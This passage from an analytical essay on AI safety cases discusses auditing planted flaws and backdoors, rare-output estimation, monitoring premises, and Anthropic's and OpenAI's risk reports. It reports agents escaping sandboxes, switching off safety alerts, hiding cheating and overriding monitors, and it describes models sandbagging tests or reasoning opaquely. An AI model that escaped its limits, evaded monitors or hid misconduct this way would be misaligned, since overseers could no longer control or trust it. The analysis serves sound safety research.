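Another behavior had a narrower trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by talking to the model, and none of the tools that used the internals helped. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Microsoft's scanner also exploits the fact that a model may reproduce the examples that taught it the flaw.

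An investigator can also fail to use good evidence that a tool provides. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating. A hit rate therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator, and a more capable agent might discover more with the same tools.

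All 56 models had a hidden behavior, so the main results do not include a false alarm rate. A real auditor has to decide which of ten suspicions is correct and also whether the model has a hidden behavior at all.

### From planted flaws to a hit rate

Suppose researchers try an audit on 14 models, each with a different planted flaw, and the audit finds all 14. If its hit rate is *h*, the chance of this result is *h*^14. Setting this to 5%, as in the rule of three, gives a 95% lower limit of 0.05^(1/14), or about 81%, so the audit could still miss 19% of such flaws. With 13 finds out of 14, the limit would be about 70%. Supporting a hit rate of 95% would take 59 finds in a row, and supporting 99% would take 299.

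The difference between a hit rate of 81% and one of 70% can determine whether a safety case succeeds. In an earlier example, the developer needed P(flaw present) to be at most 0.5%. If the initial estimate is 2%, a clean audit with a hit rate of 81% lowers it to about 0.4%, which meets the requirement, but one with a hit rate of 70% lowers it only to about 0.6%. With a hit rate of 22%, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, the estimate would still be 1.6%.

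The calculation assumes that the planted flaws are independent examples of the kind of flaw the developer wants to rule out. If Microsoft's 41 models had 41 unrelated backdoors, finding 36 would give a lower limit of about 76%. But they all have the same trigger and response, so the result is better evidence of how the scanner performs across models than across backdoors. Similarly, 16 runs against one AuditBench model give a good estimate for that model but count as only one example of a flaw.

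Anthropic has tried its own audits on several sets of deliberately misaligned models. In the Opus 4.6 report, it concludes that its methods catch at least the large majority of the concerning behaviors it studied. The numbers are small:

| Exercise | Flaws found | 95% lower limit on the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated behavioral audit of Claude Sonnet 3.5 with unusual behaviors written into its system prompt | 7 of 10 | 39% |
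| Automated behavioral audit of the four misaligned Claude Sonnet 4 models described earlier | 4 of 4 | 47% |
| A person and an automated agent auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to sabotage Anthropic | 3 of 3 | 37% |

We calculated the lower limits from the reported counts, treating each set of flaws as a random sample. The first two exercises tested behavioral methods, so they provide little evidence about inspecting a model's internals. The saboteurs in the third exercise had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

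### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

A hit rate from model organisms is only useful if real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones, and there are reasons to expect planted flaws to be easier. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models received short, narrow training aimed at one behavior. They cite Minder and colleagues' finding that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A flaw that emerged gradually from many parts of ordinary training might not leave such a concentrated trace.

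How researchers plant a flaw also affects how often the agent finds it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. If changing how the same behaviors are planted can more than halve the success rate, the rate for a flaw that nobody planted could easily fall outside this range. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which kind of training best matches the difficulty of auditing future models.

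A real flaw could also be easier to find than a planted one, because it might not have been deliberately hidden. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to resist confessing, and Anthropic extensively optimized the model in the 2025 auditing game to make its objective hard to discover. But a real flaw triggered only by a rare event would be hard to find even without such training.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview says that this model is also much more capable than the Sonnet 4 models in Anthropic's earlier experiments, and that this significantly limits the company's confidence that the findings carry over. Developers usually have to plant flaws in older or smaller models, so this problem is likely to recur with each new generation.

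The best a developer can do is plant flaws that closely resemble the ones its claim covers. To support a claim about backdoors triggered by random strings, it should plant such backdoors through each installation channel it is worried about. Emergent flaws can't be tested as directly, because nobody can select a representative sample of them to plant.

### What Anthropic's inspections covered

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Claude Opus 4.6, partly by hand and partly with AI agents. Anthropic thinks it likely, but not certain, that they would have found a coherent misaligned goal that was active in many different contexts. It does not think they would have found misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied. It also expects narrow behaviors, such as backdoors from poisoned data, to be especially hard to catch.

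The investigation therefore supports the claim that the model had no broadly active dangerous goal. It gives little support to a claim about secret triggers, and Anthropic does not use it to make one. In the later update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic still describes its inspection of recent models as limited.

Anthropic also used the internals to make its behavioral tests more informative. It added steering vectors meant to stop Opus 4.6 from recognizing that it was being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations both with and without them. This could expose a flaw that is active only when the model sees no signs of a test. The benefit depends on whether the vectors suppress all the signs the model uses.

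Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and one of Qin's coauthors, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception. The trials so far fit that view. Researchers have found many planted flaws, but success rates vary widely with how the flaw was planted, and no one has measured how often any method finds flaws that arose on their own.

Inspection may not need to be reliable if other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic takes roughly this position. It says that it does not understand the internals well enough to settle the matter by inspection alone, just as neuroscience cannot yet rule out that a person is lying. It therefore combines inspection with tests, knowledge of how the model was trained, and limits on the model's abilities.

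Combining different kinds of evidence works well if they tend to miss different flaws. A broadly active goal might leave signs in the internals even if the model behaved well in every test. But if a flaw appears only under a narrow trigger, behavioral tests and tools that read activations can both miss it because nobody supplied the trigger. Clean results from both are then not much stronger evidence than a clean result from one.

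### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Another line of research tries to calculate how often a model would produce a given output, even if nobody has seen it do so. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), working at ARC, tried to estimate how likely a model was to choose a particular word or part of a word as its next token when given inputs generated at random in a specified way. The probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

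Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. With that many random inputs, an output with a probability of one in a million would usually not appear. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran the models on about 4.3 billion inputs.

One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model produces the output only after a word that appears in one input in a million. The tester includes the word in half of the inputs, so half of the samples produce the output. Each of these inputs is 500,000 times more common than it normally is, so the tester gives it a weight of 1/500,000. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/500,000, which is the true rate of one in a million. The tester has to find inputs that produce the output, so the method is at least as hard as finding a trigger.

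The other approach, activation extrapolation, does not have this requirement. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's last activations on many inputs, splits each set into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. From 65,000 real inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the real inputs did. Activation extrapolation is more promising for undetectable flaws, but importance sampling gave better estimates in the experiments, and both did better than ordinary random sampling.

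The models had one, two or four layers, which is tiny by current standards. Parulekar and Liu (2026) used models of the same depths in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, and they point out two weaknesses in the earlier work. The two parts of the activations are not really independent, which tends to make the estimates for rare outputs too high. Wu and Hilton also adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in real use.

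Parulekar and Liu's method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the one before. The method estimates each chance separately and multiplies them. It works on activations, so it does not have to find an actual input, but it relies on a fitted description of which activations are typical. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it was more accurate than the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted as much worse, the earlier method could score better because it tends to overestimate.

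For a safety case, overestimating is better than underestimating, but an estimate that is usually too high can sometimes be too low, so it is not an upper limit. The experiments also cover only a single token, and developers would have to define harmful behavior precisely enough for a program to recognize it.

If the methods worked on large models, they could help with rare accidents. A system that handles a million requests a day would produce a one-in-a-billion output about once every three years, and a developer could learn this before release. The methods would help much less with a secret trigger, because the estimate could be correct and extremely small even though an attacker can cause the harm at will. Wu and Hilton suggest training the model to lower the estimate, which might avoid this difficulty. With activation extrapolation, this training might weaken a flaw whose trigger nobody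 had found.

### Proofs that cover every input

A proof could in principle rule out a flaw whatever the attacker does. The simplest way to prove something about a model is to run it on every possible input. This is feasible if the inputs are lists of four integers from 0 to 63, since there are about 17 million of them. It is not feasible for 100-token prompts to Wu and Hilton's models, whose 48,262-token vocabulary allows more than 10^468 such prompts.

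*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, uses an understanding of how a model works to shorten a proof of its performance. The model's task was to output the largest number in a list. If a model does this by attending more to larger numbers, a program might check that property for each pair of numbers and reason from the pairs to whole lists. With numbers from 0 to 63, there are only 4,096 pairs.

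*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A researcher writes a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns a level of accuracy that the model is certain to reach. A wrong explanation cannot make this guarantee false, because the program assumes the worst case wherever the explanation does not match the weights. It only lowers the guaranteed accuracy or lengthens the proof. This is a major advantage over searching for flaws, where a mistaken idea of how the model works can lead an auditor to overlook one.

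Gross and colleagues found that better explanations did give shorter proofs, but they worked with single-layer transformers that lacked some standard components. The main obstacle to larger models is that every explanation leaves small, patternless errors, and the proof must assume that they all push the answer in the wrong direction. Over many steps, these assumed errors can add up until the guarantee is useless, even if the actual errors would mostly cancel out. *Evaluating Explanations* cites further work on the method from 2024 and 2025, but treats the method mainly as a way to judge how good an explanation is.

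The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. A proof that a model is right on at least 99.9% of inputs allows it to be wrong on the other 0.1%, and a backdoor needs far fewer inputs. To rule out a backdoor, the proof would have to cover every input, and someone would have to formally define what counts as harmful. The correct answer is obvious when the task is to find the largest number in a list, but no comparable definition exists for subtly insecure code or bad advice.

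Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the worst-case assumption with a heuristic estimate of how the errors usually combine. This approach resembles activation extrapolation and might extend the method to larger models. But the result would no longer be a proof, and the estimate may be wrong for unusual inputs such as an attacker's trigger.

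## What monitoring in use can bound, and what it cannot

Records, training arguments and inspection are mostly meant to show that a model does not have a flaw. Monitoring and limits on what a model may do instead support the claim that if the flaw exists and something triggers it, a person or program will step in before the damage becomes serious. These safeguards lower P(not stopped, given triggered) but do not change P(flaw present), because the flaw stays in the model.

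This works even if nobody knows the trigger. A program that blocks requests to delete backups will block them whether a secret phrase, a date or an ordinary mistake prompted them. Anthropic relies on such safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6, expecting them to manage the remaining risk from context-dependent misalignment, which its other evidence addresses less well. But its report excludes threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central role, so it does not cover someone who planted a backdoor and can choose when to use it.

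### Four premises

A monitor prevents serious harm only if four premises hold:

1. The harmful attempt passes through a channel that the monitor watches.
2. The monitor recognizes the attempt as harmful.
3. A person or program responds in time to limit the damage.
4. People can reverse whatever harm the model did before the response.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so their conditional probabilities multiply. In the coding assistant example, the company estimated a 20% chance that monitoring fails because its monitor caught four out of five staged attacks. That result covers only the second premise, that the monitor recognizes the harmful attempts it sees. Suppose that 95% of harmful attempts pass through a watched channel, the company responds in time to 90% of those it recognizes, and it can reverse the harm in 90% of the remaining cases. The chance of preventing serious harm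 is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 62%, so monitoring fails about 38% of the time. The estimated chance of harm over the year rises from 0.0004 to nearly 0.0008.

These figures are averages over many kinds of attempt. An attacker who knows which channels are unwatched can make the first figure zero, however good the monitor is.

### Coverage and response times at OpenAI

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how it monitors its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) names three safeguards meant to reinforce one another: monitoring, alignment training, and security measures that limit what a model can reach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes similar layers: alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), safeguards that block certain actions, and monitoring.

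Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor all tool use. It then required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For the more capable GPT-6 Astra, it required monitoring of all tool use. An outside review of an earlier version of the monitoring system found gaps in its coverage, and OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

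In OpenAI's monitoring system, small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimated that the system requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models need to run. It did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

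In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. If the alert was of the most serious kind, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. A harmful process could therefore run for about an hour after detection even if everyone met these targets. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that since November, a system of the same name has stopped a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. When people make that decision, it can take far longer than the stop itself. Monitors can also trigger a stop automatically, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

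In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped their sandbox and compromised systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI later tested its newer monitors on a replay of the recorded activity. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, the monitors detected a different model reaching the internet during training. The alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

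The September case is better evidence, because when OpenAI improved the monitors, it already knew what had happened in July. Both cases involved conspicuous behavior, so they support the third premise more than the second.

False alarms also slow the response. If a company monitors a million sessions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff receive 1,000 false alerts daily. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on OpenAI's October account of its monitoring, says that only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Most other alerts reach staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off paging for internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A response time that holds for one kind of work may therefore not hold for another.

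### How often a monitor recognizes harm

The second premise requires a hit rate, which OpenAI has not published. Its October account, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on two related models, but OpenAI had optimized the instructions for Sol. As with planted flaws, a hit rate from staged attacks may not carry over to real ones.

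OpenAI does not yet know how well its first-stage classifiers detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, so it sends a random 5% of the activity they clear to the next stage. If the classifiers miss some kind of misbehavior completely, a single act has a 5% chance of reaching a more careful reviewer, but there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 60 separate acts will. Sampling is therefore a useful check on repeated misbehavior but offers very little protection against a single act. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the classifiers and go directly to the reviewer.

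The reviewer reads the model's written reasoning, which can reveal a plan before the model acts. A model's monitorability is how well an observer can recognize misbehavior from what the model writes and does. OpenAI reports lower monitorability in its more advanced models and says that Astra and others have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposes monitorability as the main criterion for letting models pass a first agreed capability limit.

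Training can make this worse. If a model earns less reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags its behavior. This keeps the monitor useful but gives up a chance to correct the behavior.

A hit rate measured on one model may therefore overstate the hit rate on its successor. Similarly, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6's limited ability to reason opaquely and to carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the company's monitoring and security. As models improve at both, the same safeguards support a weaker claim.

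In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether the reasoning behind covert misbehavior would be detectable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### Repeated attempts and shared triggers

A monitor that catches only some attempts can be enough if serious harm takes many steps. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each attempt and a model must succeed five times to cause serious harm. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the monitor misses all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. If serious harm takes only one act, such as deleting a company's only copy of its records, the monitor has a 50% chance of missing it.

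The 3% figure assumes that one catch is enough to stop the attacker. An attacker who needs only one success, and can try again from a new account after each failure, has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. To prevent this, the developer has to treat a catch as evidence that the model may have a flaw and restrict or withdraw the model, not just block the attempt. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use of its most cyber-capable models can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. A pause may prevent one harm but leave the trigger usable elsewhere.

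Even if the first catch stops all further attempts, some may succeed before it. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability *q*, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* attempts escape before the first catch, which is one attempt when *q* is 50% and nine when it is 10%. A developer can accept this if each success does little damage.

Independence is hard to defend when the attempts come from copies of one model. The copies have the same weights and therefore the same flaw, so they are likely to misbehave in the same way, and a monitor that misses one attempt will tend to miss the others. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attempts when the misbehavior is familiar and 10% when it is unfamiliar, and the two cases are equally likely. Its average hit rate is still 50%, but the chance that all five attempts escape is 0.5 × 0.1^5 + 0.5 × 0.9^5, or about 30%, ten times the figure for independent attempts.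 If the monitor instead catches either all of the attempts or none, with equal probability, the chance that all five escape is 50%, the same as for a single attempt.

A shared trigger can also activate every copy at once. If the trigger is a date, all the copies reach it on the same day. If it is an event, many copies may read about it within minutes. Catching the first copy then gives little warning about the rest. If 1,000 copies each take one harmful action a minute, they take 60,000 in an hour, but fewer than 600 if an automatic stop halts them after 35 seconds. A developer that plans for one misbehaving copy at a time could badly underestimate the damage.

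The monitor may share the flaw. OpenAI's reviewer is a language model that sees the same context as the agent it checks. If both models learned from the same poisoned documents, a trigger in that context could affect both. A monitor with a different origin reduces this risk, but the two-channel reliability bound discussed earlier would still need an allowance for other shared causes. A misbehaving model may also interfere with the monitor. OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened and switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

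### What a quiet record proves

A developer may point to a long period of monitored use without serious harm. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an early example. Over five months, OpenAI reviewed tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no real case in its most severe category.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but it has to allow for what the monitor misses. If serious misbehavior occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions and the monitor detects a share *h* of it, the chance of detecting none in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *ph*)^*n*. If none is detected, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 3/(*nh*). For ten million sessions, this is 3 in 10 million with a perfect monitor, 6 in 10 million if the monitor detects half of the misbehavior, and 3 in 100,000 if it detects 1%. If the monitor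 cannot detect the misbehavior, finding none puts no upper limit on *p*.

This bound is again finding-based, so it does not cover a trigger that has not yet arisen. The Hugging Face incident came four months after OpenAI published this record. It involved cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not active, so the coding agents' quiet record was no evidence about it.

Real use can still reveal flaws that tests miss, because some failures appear only when a model encounters the full range of real-world use (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). If a model misbehaves whenever it sees no signs of a test, ordinary use triggers the flaw immediately. Provided its misses are independent, even a monitor that recognizes only 10% of this misbehavior would almost certainly catch some of it within 100 sessions, so a first week with no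 detections is strong evidence that the flaw is absent.

Models sometimes behave better in real use than in tests, contrary to expectation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study in which models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the evaluation itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests helped compare models.

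### Restrictions that need no recognition

Engineers rely on tests for evidence that a learned monitor correctly identifies harmful behavior, so the monitor could have undetectable flaws of its own. A simple fixed restriction avoids this problem because engineers can argue directly from its code that it works on every input.

Control Room is partly a restriction of this kind. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission before producing output. The software refuses if someone has stopped the job, and it refuses every request if Control Room itself fails. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because it has fewer and more uniform code paths than individual research jobs. This makes it easier to verify the claim that a stopped job cannot produce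 more output after 35 seconds. The claim holds even if the prompt contains a trigger nobody knows about.

A person or monitor still has to decide to stop the job, and stopping the output does not recall an email the model has already sent.

The payment limit described earlier needs no such decision. Suppose the program limits each payment to $500 and allows at most 20 payments a day. An agent that cannot get around the program can then lose at most $10,000 a day through payments. But if each of 1,000 copies has its own limit, a shared trigger could cost $10 million a day, so the limit has to cover all the copies together.

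A sandbox is also a restriction, but usually not a simple one, because its isolation depends on the network, the software inside it and every service the model can reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face incident moved beyond the intended boundaries despite existing controls. OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models, and has since designed its network controls so that compromising one component does not give a model unauthorized access to the internet. Requiring a second failure makes such access less likely, unless the same mistake causes both failures.

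Restrictions also make a model less useful. OpenAI no longer connects the training environments for its most advanced models to the live internet, but its employees can give models they use internally access to the internet, workplace messages, code and company systems. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI relies more heavily on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring during internal use. As a developer gives a model more freedom, the safety case depends more on recognizing when the model misuses it.

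### Harm that looks like ordinary output

OpenAI's investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. People can often recognize these actions without knowing the correct answer to the model's task. Subtly wrong advice is much harder to recognize because it comes through the same channel and in the same form as good advice.

Anthropic gives the example of a model that slightly misrepresents research results. The errors could accumulate until the company trusts an unreliable safeguard, which the model could then exploit. A monitor could read and approve every sentence without detecting the harm. To detect it, the monitor would have to repeat some of the research or compare the results with independent evidence.

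Sheahan uses reasoning models to search real conversations for user responses that suggest a model has done something wrong. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but it depends on users noticing them. A programmer may complain at once about code that crashes, but might not notice a security hole for months. By then the code could be running in many products, and an attacker may already have used the hole to steal data.

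Checking the output before anyone relies on it gives the developer another chance to catch errors. Anthropic monitors pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) as one of its safeguards. A fixed rule can also catch some errors. For example, a hospital program could reject any prescription above a drug's maximum dose. But it would accept a normal dose of the wrong drug, so someone who knows the patient would still have to check the prescription.

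## How published safety arguments combine these grounds

Anthropic publishes risk reports that combine training arguments, inspection, tests and monitoring into one judgment. The first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), describes the risk as of summer 2025. Reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview followed in February and April 2026, and the company now also issues a general Risk Report every few months. All of these reports assess the risk that a model commits sabotage without anyone asking it to. They rate this risk with phrases such as "very low" rather than probabilities, so a reader has to study the argument's structure to see which claims matter most.

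### From limited abilities to good intentions

The pilot relied heavily on what Opus 4 could not do. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, and that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks even when told to. It also argued that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's summary of the pilot calls the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The pilot gave strong reassurance about covert action over a long period but less about one-off actions, so it helps little with a backdoor, which may need to work only once.

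By February 2026, Anthropic's models could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four claims:

1. Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous coherent goals.
2. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals. The assessment included simulated scenarios, inspection of the internals, monitoring of trial use and outside testing.
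3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this assessment.
4. Its limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

Anthropic considers none of the first three claims sufficient alone, but concludes from all three that the chance of dangerous coherent goals is very low. However, the claims are not independent. Claim 2 depends on claim 3, because a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model can deceive the assessors. Claim 1 depends partly on the clean record of earlier models, which is also stronger evidence if those models could not hide their goals.

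Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the same four claims to the whole company, including models it runs only internally. It rates the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", as the Opus 4.6 report does.

In April, Anthropic changed the argument again for Mythos Preview. The model was a bigger step up in ability than earlier releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its predecessors' record. The model also had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration, so limited access could not rule them out. Anthropic therefore based its case on estimates of how likely the model is to attempt harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It rated the risk very low, but higher than for previous models. It also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed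 significant risks with this model, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable ones.

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, discusses Anthropic's claim that the assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. It argues that such assessments are not yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. If so, the argument depends heavily on the estimate made before the assessment, and a weaker assessment would have led to a similar conclusion.

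### The formula of August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the situation as of July 15, when the company's most capable models were Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through its argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after safeguards. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would clearly object to it and it could plausibly influence the model's output. Under this definition, a dormant backdoor adds to the risk to the extent that something might trigger it.

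The total has three parts:

Total risk = unintended misalignment, listed pathways + unintended misalignment, other pathways + engineered misalignment.

Unintended misalignment, which Anthropic calls "naturally emerging", corresponds to emergent flaws. Engineered misalignment, which includes data poisoning, corresponds to planted flaws, whether a person or an AI planted them. The listed pathways are eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as putting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, or copying itself out of the company's control.

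Anthropic divides the first part further into known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment needs conditions narrow enough for both to miss. For each kind,

Risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm the safeguards do not prevent.

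This resembles the three-factor formula introduced earlier, except that the expected harm includes the chance of a trigger. As the commentary points out, these equations are true by definition. They organize the argument, but any reason to think the risk is low must come from the claims in the table.

| Part of the risk | Anthropic's claim before safeguards | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
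| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low, but with less confidence than the claim about pervasive misalignment | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Other pathways | The eight listed pathways are sufficient | – |
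| Engineered misalignment | Risk is low | – |

Emergent flaws that no test can trigger belong under unknown context-dependent misalignment. According to thezvi, the arguments about this category are weak and mostly appeal to experience. The commentary also disputes that such misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, because the context that triggers it could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a situation where the model has a lot to gain.

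An experiment in the August report illustrates how a learned flaw can be largely confined to certain contexts. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward. When a task involved a grader or some idea of reward, the model often did whatever raised its score, including in ways it had not practiced. If told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. But on one set of impossible programming tasks, it cheated significantly less when the prompt presented them as a test for cheating. In situations without a grader or reward, it still seemed fairly well aligned, so an auditor who used only those situations would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

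The claim that the eight pathways are sufficient is also hard to test. Anthropic chose the pathways and then explained why each was unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. The commentary objects that success on those eight is weak evidence about an unexpected ninth, unless Anthropic prepared its defenses without the eight in mind.

### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic's first claim in the August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to oversee them. The table omits this claim, but several claims in the table depend on it. Anthropic infers that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely partly because it has seen no sign of such misalignment. It expects safeguards to work partly because a model would have to think about a harmful plan repeatedly and would probably be caught at least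 once. Both inferences are much weaker if models can hide what they are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if its claim about covert capabilities were false.

The formula makes it easy to overlook this dependence because P(it occurs) and the share of harm not prevented appear as separate factors. For illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it lacks them, the chance of serious misalignment is 1% and safeguards fail to prevent 10% of the harm. If it has them, a clean record is less reassuring, so the chance of misalignment is 10%, and safeguards fail to prevent 90% of the harm. Multiplying the averages of the two factors gives 0.0145 × 0.14, or about 0.2%. The correct figure is 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.55%. More than four-fifths of this comes from the case where the model has strong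 covert capabilities, so better safeguards against models without them could reduce the total by less than a fifth.

The evidence for the claim comes from tests in which models struggled to reason without writing it down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only at well-chosen moments. The commentary notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize these tests and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists among its concerns that it may be wrong about covert capabilities.

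Even if the scores are genuine, they are evidence against scheming but not against a secret trigger, because a model needs no skill to hide a dormant backdoor.

Incidents at Anthropic show that misbehavior can also go unnoticed when nobody is looking for it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the models were running without cyber safeguards for testing and reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in this evaluation, and Anthropic discovered the three break-ins only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

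According to thezvi, Anthropic's routine monitoring also samples only 0.2% of one category of internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of three incidents would be about 0.6%, so a model could escape notice there without trying to hide. An argument from limited covert capabilities therefore also needs evidence that monitoring covered the relevant activity.

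Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the August report, citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" and attributed the change to greater uncertainty. Anthropic had also inferred from deliberately misaligned models that severe misalignment would be unlikely to arise unless someone trained for it, and would be easy to notice if it did. It became less confident in this inference after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

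In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a cybersecurity test, again without cyber safeguards. The model then took a series of unauthorized actions online. The incident was still under analysis at the end of August.

### A separate term for planted flaws

The Opus 4.6 report covers whether the model might poison its successors' training data but leaves out deliberate harm by humans, so the same backdoor could be in scope if an AI planted it and largely out of scope if an employee did. The claim that Opus 4.6 probably had no dangerous goals also depended partly on nobody having poisoned that model's training data.

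The Mythos Preview update excludes intentional misuse but covers the possible sources of a flaw in more detail. Anthropic groups backdoors from data poisoning with other problems that it expects to be detectable in post-training data or in the design of training environments. It monitors the model's attempts at reinforcement learning tasks and uses the same tools to filter examples for other post-training. This could reveal a backdoor planted during post-training, but probably not one planted in pretraining whose trigger never appears in post-training, because the model would behave normally throughout.

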